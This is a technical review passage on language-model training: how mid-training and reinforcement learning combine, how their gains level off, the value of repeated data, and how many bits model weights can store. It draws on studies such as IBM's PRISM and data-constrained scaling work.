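The broadest test of a realistic mid-training stage is IBM's *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which used seven finished base models from IBM, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, with 3 billion to 24 billion parameters. It trained each model on about 27 billion more tokens, less than 0.2% of the number used to pretrain Llama 3 8B, and then applied reinforcement learning. The mid-training data mixed general web text with mathematics, code, worked scientific reasoning and some chat.

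The table shows percentage scores before and after mid-training. The mathematics score is the average of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two years of AIME, a harder American school competition. The code score is the average of two programming tests. The science score is from GPQA-Diamond, which has very difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Base model | Mathematics | Code | Science |
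|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 |
| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 |

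Mathematics scores ranged from 0.6 to 26.3 before mid-training and from 36 to 49 afterward. Granite-4 Micro started highest and gained least. Mid-training therefore seems to have brought every base model to roughly the highest level attainable with that data, and a second round on the same mixture would probably add much less.

Some of the gain also came from the models learning to write out their reasoning, a change that can happen only once. Granite-3.3's median answer to a MATH500 problem grew from 120 tokens to 2,254. The base already knew more mathematics than its score of 9% suggests, because it solved 56% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mid-training raised that to 74%. Questions in GPQA, the science benchmark, have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and most of the bases started slightly below that. Nemotron-H's 4.2% is so far below chance that the model probably often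 failed to give a usable answer.

Test settings can even reverse the result. In the main comparison, Nemotron-H's MATH500 score rose from 49% to 77% after mid-training. When Runwal and colleagues also tested both versions on 200 of these problems, asking for step-by-step reasoning with a limit of 7,680 tokens, the base scored 67% and the mid-trained model 62%.

### What reinforcement learning added

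For the next stage, Runwal and colleagues used problems with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The table shows three of the models through both stages.

| Model | Subject | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | Mathematics | 9.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
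| | Code | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.4 |
| | Science | 22.6 | 29.1 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.6 | 41.3 | 48.1 |
| | Code | 0.1 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| | Science | 26.9 | 24.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 2.2 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| | Code | 0.0 | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| | Science | 20.2 | 21.0 | 36.0 |

Averaged over the three subjects, mid-training added 14 to 18 points and reinforcement learning added another 9 to 12. In mathematics, at least 85% of each model's gain came from mid-training, but in science more than three quarters came from reinforcement learning. The last column slightly overstates the gain from reinforcement learning because it shows the best checkpoint of each run.

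Mid-training on science data prepared Llama for reinforcement learning, even though it produced almost no immediate gain in science. A developer who tested the model straight after mid-training might have called this a plateau. Runwal and colleagues also mid-trained each model without science data. After the same reinforcement learning, the models that had seen science in mid-training scored 11 to 17 points higher on GPQA than those that had not. Adding science to the reinforcement learning data instead changed the overall average by less than 2 points.

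Reinforcement learning applied directly to four of the bases, without mid-training, left three near zero on AIME, while Nemotron-H made moderate progress. Granite-3.3 finished about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 lower in code and 5 lower in science than it did with mid-training. In IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, Runwal concludes that mid-training and reinforcement learning "are not interchangeable stages".

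This comparison put the raw bases at a disadvantage. Runwal and colleagues used only mathematics problems that their mid-trained Granite model had solved exactly once in 16 tries. A raw base would rarely solve such problems, so it would have few rewards to learn from. The mid-trained models had also received more training in total. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, made a fairer comparison, with equal compute, on synthetic arithmetic puzzles. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest puzzles, although their models had only 100 million weights.

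### Broad and sparse changes to the weights

Runwal and colleagues measured how far each stage moved the weights by dividing the size of the change by the size of the original weights. For Granite-3.3, this ratio was 0.175 for mid-training and 0.0003 for reinforcement learning, almost 600 times smaller. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the individual weights by at least 1%, while reinforcement learning changed only 4% by that much in Granite-3.3 and 6.5% in Nemotron-H. Some of this difference probably comes from learning rates, which developers usually set much lower in reinforcement learning.

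A larger change in a model's weights is not necessarily more useful. Mid-training moved Granite's weights almost equally far with and without science data, but in quite different directions. The model trained with science data later scored 52.9 on GPQA, while the one trained without it scored 35.5. Reinforcement learning moved the weights of the raw base models about as far as those of the mid-trained models, but with much worse results.

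Changing nearly all the weights can damage abilities that the new data do not exercise. Mid-training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens. After mid-training on data that included mathematics and code, Granite-3.3's score on RULER, a set of long-document tests, fell from 59 to 6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

### What one stage implies about a second

Runwal and colleagues varied the length of mid-training for only one model, Granite-4 Micro, using a mixture of mathematics and code.

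| Mid-training tokens | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| 10.5 billion | 40.2 | 9.6 |
| 15.7 billion | 42.1 | 9.0 |
| 26.2 billion | 42.2 | 8.7 |
| 31.5 billion | 42.4 | 7.6 |

The first 10.5 billion tokens added 13.9 points in mathematics, and the next 21 billion added 2.2. Code scores fell as training continued. These results show the effect of training length only over a narrow range, because the longest stage was just three times as long as the shortest. Chance could easily explain differences of a few tenths of a point.

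The mathematics score had levelled off at about 42. In another experiment, which included science data, Runwal and colleagues doubled the training sequence length to 16,000 tokens while keeping the total number of tokens about the same, and the mathematics average rose from 43.0 to 46.5. Longer sequences leave room for longer chains of reasoning, so the plateau at 42 came at least partly from the training recipe rather than from a limit of the model.

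The closest thing to a second round was an attempt to repair the damage to Granite-3.3's long-document skills. After mid-training on mathematics and code, the model trained for another 1,000 steps on long sequences, which included code examples with longer reasoning. Its RULER score recovered from 6 to 38, and its code average rose from 10.7 to 25.5, a larger gain than in the first round. Mathematics slipped from 45.0 to 42.6 and science from 19.0 to 14.5. A second round can therefore improve a subject more than the first did when it brings better data for that subject. However, this is a single case, and no model in the study received a third round.

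### Mid-training as a bridge between kinds of data

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong suggest that such a short stage can help so much because it bridges the distance between general web text and the tasks that follow. They pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens of web text. Partway through, they replaced some of the text with code, mathematics, instructions, general knowledge or better web pages. Then they fine-tuned every model on the same tasks.

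Only code and mathematics data lowered the loss much, and mainly on matching tasks. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a mixture with 20% code lowered the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888. A mixture with 12% mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. On science questions and general instructions, no mixture lowered the loss by more than 0.006.

They explain the pattern with a quantity called *proximity advantage*:

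PA = prox(M, T) − prox(W, T)

Here M is the mid-training mixture, T is the data for the final task and W is the original web text. The function prox measures how similar the token frequencies of two collections are. Code and mathematics are very unlike web text, so data close to them can have a large advantage. Instructions in ordinary English are already close to web text, so the possible advantage is small. This measure had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement on the final task in the smallest models, and a weaker one in larger models.

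The account also explains why mid-training can reduce forgetting. Liu, Neubig and Xiong derive an upper limit on how much fine-tuning raises the loss on the original data. One part depends on how strongly the old and new data pull the weights in different directions, and the other grows with the gap between the model's starting loss on the new task and the lowest loss it could reach. Mid-training shrinks that gap before fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning has less to change.

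If this account is right, returns should shrink once the training mixture is close to the target. The second round is compared with continuing on the first mixture rather than on web text, so its advantage is prox(M2, T) − prox(M1, T). Suppose, with invented numbers, that proximity to the target is 0.3 for web text, 0.7 for the first mixture and 0.75 for the second. The first round then has an advantage of 0.4, while the second has only 0.05, and more of the first mixture has none. Nobody has tested this prediction, because the experiments had only one mid-training stage. It also covers only the benefit of moving to better-matched data. More tokens of the same kind could still lower the loss along an ordinary power law, and a new target would again be far from the training mixture.

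The timing of the code data also mattered. When Liu, Neubig and Xiong introduced code after 12 billion tokens of pretraining, a mixture with 80% code gave the best result on code, but when they waited until 105 billion tokens, 80% code did much worse than 10%. In a related test with a 160-million-parameter model, about 23 billion tokens of code spread over most of training gave a lower loss on Python than 45 billion concentrated at the end (2.134 compared with 2.219).

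They suggest that models pass through a "plasticity window" during which they adapt easily. The learning rate fell throughout these runs, which could explain why late code helped less, but it less easily explains why more of it did worse. The IBM results are also evidence against a window that closes permanently, because all seven bases had finished pretraining. When Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite-4 Micro from three points in its development, the latest gave the best MATH500 score, 77% compared with 66% and 62%. The latest base may have been stronger to begin with, but its longer prior training did not stop it from learning.

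### How gains from reinforcement learning level off

Reinforcement learning produces a differently shaped curve from next-token training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 tries each. R0 is the starting pass rate, and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

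Suppose a model starts at 0.21 and has a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and a steepness of 2.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.410 | – |
| 4,000 | 0.530 | 0.120 |
| 8,000 | 0.586 | 0.056 |
| 16,000 | 0.604 | 0.017 |
| 32,000 | 0.608 | 0.005 |

Late in this run, each doubling closes about three quarters of the remaining gap, so reinforcement learning can reach a practical plateau within a few doublings. On a power law with a scaling exponent of 0.1, each doubling closes only about 7%, so the gains continue for much longer. Part of this difference comes from the choice of measure, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, whereas a small loss can keep shrinking towards its floor.

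Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, including 100,000 for their longest run, on a model with 8 billion weights. They fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and it closely predicted the second half. Companies have also quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1.

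The ceiling depended on the training recipe as well as the base. In an early version of the recipe, computing the final layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, using larger batches and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the compute. Other choices mainly affected speed, such as how rewards are scaled and whether the model keeps generating answers while its weights are being updated.

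After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, reversing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling, A, which had an error of about 0.02. Even numerical precision made little difference in the 8-billion-weight model. Some of the earlier low ceilings were therefore probably caused by unstable training, which several different changes could fix. A developer whose run levelled off at 0.52 could easily have blamed the base model instead of the training.

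Early results can also be misleading. Larger batches and longer answers slowed progress at first but led to higher ceilings. Near its midpoint, a sigmoid is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so early measurements may not show where it will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried both shapes and found that how accurately each predicted later scores depended on the training data and the subject of the test.

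Each of these curves describes one base. A developer could measure what another round of mid-training adds by fitting a curve before and after it and comparing the ceilings. The IBM experiments do not show whether mid-training raised the ceiling or only helped the models approach it faster, because many of their reinforcement learning curves were still rising at the end.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

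Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually compare pass@1, the share of problems solved in one try, with pass@k, the share solved at least once in k tries. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of its tries will almost always fail on a single try, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their bases in one try but worse when k reaches the hundreds, as recounted in *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026).

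Yang tested 20 released models on physics and mathematics problems and compared each with the model it had started from. He divided the change in pass@1 into *finishing* before the token limit, *reliability* in finished answers, and *reach*. Reach counts the problems that only the released model solved at least once in eight tries, minus those that only the starting model did. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set of problems.

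When the starting models often ran out of tokens, reinforcement learning mostly helped by getting them to finish within the limit. On problems where it had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. When the starting models already had enough tokens, training mostly made them more reliable. However, all 20 trained models started from models that had already learned to reason at length, so they may have had less to gain than a raw base model.

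In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual decisions that reinforcement learning changes, using a Qwen base with 4 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base write the answers but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and raised the base's score to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Simply starting every answer with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

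The base could therefore carry out most of the reasoning but often failed to choose the right direction. Merely favouring the base's most likely answers did not help on AIME. Reinforcement learning supplied the decisive choices and the base supplied almost all the rest of each solution, so this result fully supports neither side.

Other experiments have found larger extensions. In *KARL* (2026), a model was trained with reinforcement learning to search for information. After three rounds, its best of two attempts beat the base model's best of 16. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model initially produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when it rewarded only complete success, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. However, a base model that succeeds once in 200 tries already has the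 ability as measured by pass@256, so this result does not show that the behaviour was entirely new.

Complete failure is a serious obstacle for a mechanical reason. In a common method, the size of the update for each answer depends on its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + ε)

The average and standard deviation are taken over the rewards for all answers to the same problem, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related limit. When a model receives rewards only for final answers, a large improvement on the base model can require an exponential number of attempts in the worst case.

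Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this obstacle by training the model on a teacher's solutions before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Each time, they used about 20 problems that the model had solved rarely or never in 256 tries. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the teacher supplied new reasoning, the gain does not show what a model can discover through reinforcement learning alone.

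Puzzle experiments help reconcile the two sides. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained base models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Within that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Reinforcement learning also extended the model's skills to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when 1% of the pretraining data covered that setting, but not when 0.1% or less did.

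The results on larger models also depend on the task. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics. Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task that the base rarely solved. On mathematics tests, pass@1024 usually fell even though pass@1 rose. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that such losses may occur because training settles on a wrong approach before the model happens to sample a rare correct one. If so, the losses should concentrate on problems that the base solves only occasionally.

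Reinforcement learning usually needs some successes to reinforce. A round of mid-training that raises the success rate on a problem from zero to 1% would barely change the base's scores, but it could make the problem learnable in the next stage. During reinforcement learning, Runwal and colleagues' mid-trained Granite model began to solve programming problems that it had failed in all 16 earlier tries. It may already have been able to solve these problems occasionally, because a model with a 2% success rate would fail all 16 tries 72% of the time.

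### Training every stage with one algorithm

If the value of mid-training depends on the reinforcement learning that follows, it makes sense to plan the two together. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes removing the boundary between them. Pretraining and mid-training already train the model to make given text more likely. In the proposed form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem and trains on the correct ones as if they were ordinary text. Each correct answer is weighted by 1 divided by the share of answers that were correct. If 2 of 16 are correct, each gets a weight of 8, which keeps easy problems from dominating training just because they produce more correct answers.

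A single algorithm can then train on web text, specialised data and the model's own answers in any proportions. Song and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model pretrained on 20 billion tokens. The conventional version had a separate mid-training stage on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. In the unified version, they mixed the solutions into the last part of pretraining and could keep using them during reinforcement learning.

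When mid-training was a separate stage, extending it beyond its best length lowered accuracy after reinforcement learning. When the solutions were mixed into pretraining instead, using more of them continued to help, even when the model saw the same 510 million tokens about four times. The best models trained on the mixture had higher final accuracy than the staged ones, although a staged model had scored higher than any of them before reinforcement learning. At least in this small model, some of the harm from longer mid-training therefore came from training on the new data as a separate block. Staged training still gave better accuracy at medium compute budgets.

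Song and colleagues also tested whether mixing helps a model learn its next task. They trained a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, mixing in mid-training data for 0.5% to 5% of the tokens. They then trained all versions on code with the same reinforcement learning. The mixed versions started with lower coding accuracy than the staged version but finished with higher accuracy on both tests.

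A developer using this method would decide how much of each kind of data to add next, without having to count rounds of mid-training. Song and colleagues expect some stages to remain, because adapting a finished model to a new task will still require separate training.

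## Limits of a fixed model size: repeated data and storage capacity

Repeated mid-training faces two limits that better timing of the training stages cannot remove. Once a developer has used all the good text on a subject, the next round has to repeat some of it. A model with a fixed number of weights can also store only a limited amount of information. Researchers have measured both limits, but their estimates depend heavily on how they trained their models.

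### The value of repeated text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion weights. Some made up to 1,500 passes through the same text. The first few repeats were almost as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once.

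They converted repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text, D':

D' = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four passes through a text are equivalent to one pass through 3.7 times as much unique text. The multiple rises to 10.5 for 16 passes and 14.9 for 40, and it can never exceed 16, so a developer with 50 billion tokens of mathematics could at best match a single pass through 800 billion unique tokens.

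In this formula, the benefit of repeating data can fall to zero, but repetition never makes the model worse. Real models can overfit by learning details of the training text that do not help them predict new text. The loss of some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, including those trained for 44 passes, rose partway through training, which the formula did not predict.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the harm directly by comparing each model trained on repeated text with two others of the same size. One was trained on a single pass through the same text, and the other on an equal number of tokens, all new. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens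 per weight. Where the comparison was possible, about a quarter of the models trained on repeated text ended up worse than after one pass.

The extra loss compared with all-new text followed a simple formula:

extra loss = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = R · N/U

N is the number of weights, and the loss is in bits per byte of text, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. If a model with 8 billion weights makes four passes through 10 billion tokens, z is 2.4 and the extra loss is 0.052. With 100 billion unique tokens, the extra loss is only 0.004. This example extrapolates well beyond the models used to fit the formula, which had at most 361 million weights and were trained from scratch. It still suggests that repeating a small specialised collection will soon stop helping a large base model. In separate runs on 1 billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model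 with 127 million weights and after about four for one with 2 billion.

The loss also depended on how the repeats were ordered and on the type of text. Training on each portion many times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out. By the 16th pass, a model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest loss, while one trained on books had not started to get worse.

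Repeating good text can still be better than adding poorer text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that, with suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes through a heavily filtered dataset can beat one pass through the original dataset, which is ten times larger. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result in post-training. For the same number of updates, many passes through 200 long reasoning examples improved Olmo3-7B more than one pass through larger sets, and caused less forgetting.

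### How stronger regularization lowered the floor

In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, extra passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and so did extra weights. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was about 3.75.

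The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. When Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size, larger models kept improving:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of weights. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the floor is 3.43.

Kim and colleagues fitted this curve to four models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. By the formula, the largest model's loss is already within 0.04 of the floor, so the extrapolation is short. The close fit is weak evidence in itself, because a curve with three adjustable constants can easily match four points. It is more convincing that refitting the curve with different random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02, and that the original curve predicted the losses of new models with 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion weights to within 0.008.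 They still advise taking their floors "with a grain of salt", especially those that require several extrapolations in a row.

They found lower loss floors with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each was enough to get below 3.43, the floor for a single model of any size.

| Recipe, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss |
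|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, floor as the model grows | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of models with 300 million weights, floor as members are added | 3.34 |
| Ensemble, floor as both the number and size of the members grow | 3.17 |

An ensemble has more weights, so these floors do not directly apply to a fixed-size model. But Kim and colleagues also achieved most of the improvement with a single small model. A model with 300 million weights had reached a loss of 3.57 with strong weight decay. They then trained a new model of the same size on the original 200 million tokens mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight such models, and it reached 3.36. When the generated text came from only one model of that size, the new model reached 3.44. So 3.57 was not the lowest loss that a model with 300 million weights could reach with this amount of human-written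 text.

The new models started from random weights, so this does not show that further training would have improved the old ones as much. In a smaller experiment with continued pretraining, Kim and colleagues separately trained copies of Llama 3B on mathematics, then averaged their weights into one model of the original size. The average score on three mathematics tests was 38.9 with two copies and 41.3 with eight. A single round of mid-training may therefore fall short partly because of chance differences between runs, which averaging can reduce.

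### Why a fitted floor can move

A fitted floor applies to one training recipe, because it is extrapolated from that recipe's results. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) improved on strong weight decay by also training each model to predict the next token when random parts of the preceding text were hidden. This lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on 100 million unique tokens. With 200 to 400 million unique tokens, they estimate that the method helps about as much as 30% more unique text would.

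Changing the weight decay had a much larger effect. On the same 100 million tokens, a model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.88 with the usual value and 3.42 with a stronger one. A developer who had tried only the usual value could easily have mistaken overfitting for the model's limit. Changing the training recipe also moved the performance ceilings in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments.

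The floor also depends on which curve researchers fit. Kim and colleagues estimated the floor for four amounts of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and extrapolated to an unlimited amount. This gave floors between 1.89 and 1.96 for all their recipes. Xu and colleagues fitted a different formula to their own models and got a floor of 0.306 for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. A loss of 1.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 15% for the correct token, while 0.306 corresponds to 74%.

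Differences between the two setups explain only part of this gap. With 200 million unique tokens, the two estimates for an infinitely large single model are 3.43 and about 3.06. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from extrapolating from at most 1.6 billion tokens to infinity. As with the shared floor in Liew and Kato's law, measurements over a short range do not determine the curve's limit.

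Xu and colleagues' formula also implies something different about training a fixed-size model on more text. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, more text lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more, so they combined the two terms before applying an exponent:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

A, B, α and ρ are fitted constants. When the model is small, the size term dominates the sum, and reducing the data term makes little difference to the total. This formula predicted the losses of models trained on 400 million unique tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the older formula. If the pattern also holds at trillions of tokens, a fixed-size base will gain less and less from new text as its size becomes the main limit. The experiments stopped at 1.4 billion weights and 400 million unique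 tokens, so they cannot show when this would happen to a modern base.

### How many bits a weight can store

Researchers can also study the limit of size by measuring how much information a model can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because they chose the facts at random, they could calculate that each person's facts, excluding the name, contained about 47 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

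They varied the number of people and the size of the model, then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store the facts as accurately as each model knew them. Fully trained models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 100 million weights could store the facts about roughly 4 million people.

A model had to see each fact about 1,000 times, usually in different wording, to store 2 bits per weight. After 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit per weight. A fixed-size model can therefore keep gaining knowledge from the same facts over hundreds of exposures. When seven out of eight tokens came from useless text, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful text reduced the loss after 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. A model that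 fails to absorb new facts may therefore still have plenty of capacity to store them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models store by training them on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely possibilities, so it carried 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, only 1 more bit is needed to identify it, so the model has stored the other 10. Adding up the stored bits for all the tokens gives the total.

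Researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until the amount of information they stored stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equal to about 36,000 sequences of 64 tokens. Models with 100,000 to 20 million weights stored an average of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

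The result depends on the task as well as the model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to small transformers learning random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. Here is what each estimate would mean for a model with 8 billion weights, if the figures hold at that size:

| What the model stores | Bits per weight | Total storage |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 gigabytes |
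| Facts seen about 100 times | 1 | 1 gigabyte |
| Facts seen about 1,000 times | 2 | 2 gigabytes |
| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes |

The weights themselves take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Even with an agreed figure for storage capacity, it would be hard to say how much real knowledge fits in a model. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion weights and 100 passes.

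### Why full storage does not end learning

A model's storage capacity does not set a number of tokens after which it can learn nothing more. If every token carried 11 bits of unpredictable information, as in the random sequences, a model with 8 billion weights storing 3.6 bits each would be full after 2.6 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion, more than 5,000 times as many. OLMo-1B's performance before fine-tuning kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, although at 3.6 bits per weight it had room for only about 0.001 bits per token.

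Models can train for so long because most text repeats words, facts and patterns that occur elsewhere. A model that has learned a rule of grammar does not have to store every sentence that obeys it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on small datasets of real text, the models memorised individual passages. Once a dataset exceeded the models' capacity, they memorised less about each passage and learned more general patterns. The loss on new text began to fall only at that point.

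The number of tokens needed to fill a model therefore depends on how much new information the model keeps from each one. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would fill up after 16 trillion tokens if it kept 0.001 bits from each, but after only 1.6 trillion if it kept 0.01. The number of bits kept per token of ordinary text is unknown, and it would change with every new dataset. A full model can also replace old information with new. It would then gain new facts but lose rare old ones, and replay would only shift the balance between them.

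### When improvement on some tokens costs others

A model's loss can also start falling more slowly long before it reaches any lower limit. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied the loss curves of models with 14 million to 472 million weights, along with two larger OLMo models. On log-log axes, each curve resembled a steep straight line followed by a much flatter one. This change, which they call *loss deceleration*, came after about 4,000 to 6,000 training steps, so a finished base model passed this point long before mid-training.

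After the slowdown, the loss approximately follows:

L(T) = L_d · (t_d/T)^r

T is the number of training steps so far, t_d is the step where the slowdown occurs, L_d is the loss at that step, and r is the rate of improvement afterwards. The last column of the table gives this formula's estimate of the gain from doubling the length of each run.

| Model | Loss at the slowdown | Rate r | Final loss | Gain from another doubling |
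|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 | 0.035 |
| 144 million weights | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 | 0.047 |
| OLMo-1B | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 | 0.056 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 | 0.073 |

Larger models reach a lower loss before their improvement slows, but they still have more to gain from further training because they improve faster than smaller models after the slowdown.

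Mircea and colleagues trace the slowdown to conflict between tokens. Each update lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others. Suppose the loss on one token falls by 0.6 and the loss on another rises by 0.5. The total change is 1.1, but the net improvement is only 0.1, so 91% of the change cancels out. In their models, the canceled share rose from about 50% to 95% during the slowdown, which by itself slowed progress tenfold. The loss changes on individual tokens also became smaller, but this slowed progress only 1.5-fold.

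The conflict arises because different tokens push the same weights in opposite directions. A larger model has more weights, so it has more ways to improve its prediction of one token without harming another. Mircea and colleagues found that larger models had more weights with relatively little conflict, and that less of their improvement cancelled out after the slowdown. The link to model size is less certain than the cancellation itself, because conflict averaged over all the weights was higher in larger models. The weight analysis also examines updates individually, whereas the loss depends on the combined effect of many updates.

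The slowdown can easily look like a plateau. By the formula, 20% more training steps would lower the loss by 0.009 for the smallest model and by 0.020 for OLMo-7B. A test that cannot detect differences below 0.01 would detect only OLMo-7B's gain. Real mid-training would also change the data and the learning rate, so these figures only illustrate the effect of the slope.

After the slowdown, each doubling of training lowers the loss by about the same percentage. Near a floor, that percentage would shrink towards zero. A developer would need several doublings to distinguish the two patterns, and most mid-training rounds add much less than one doubling.

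## OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026: flat loss, rising capability

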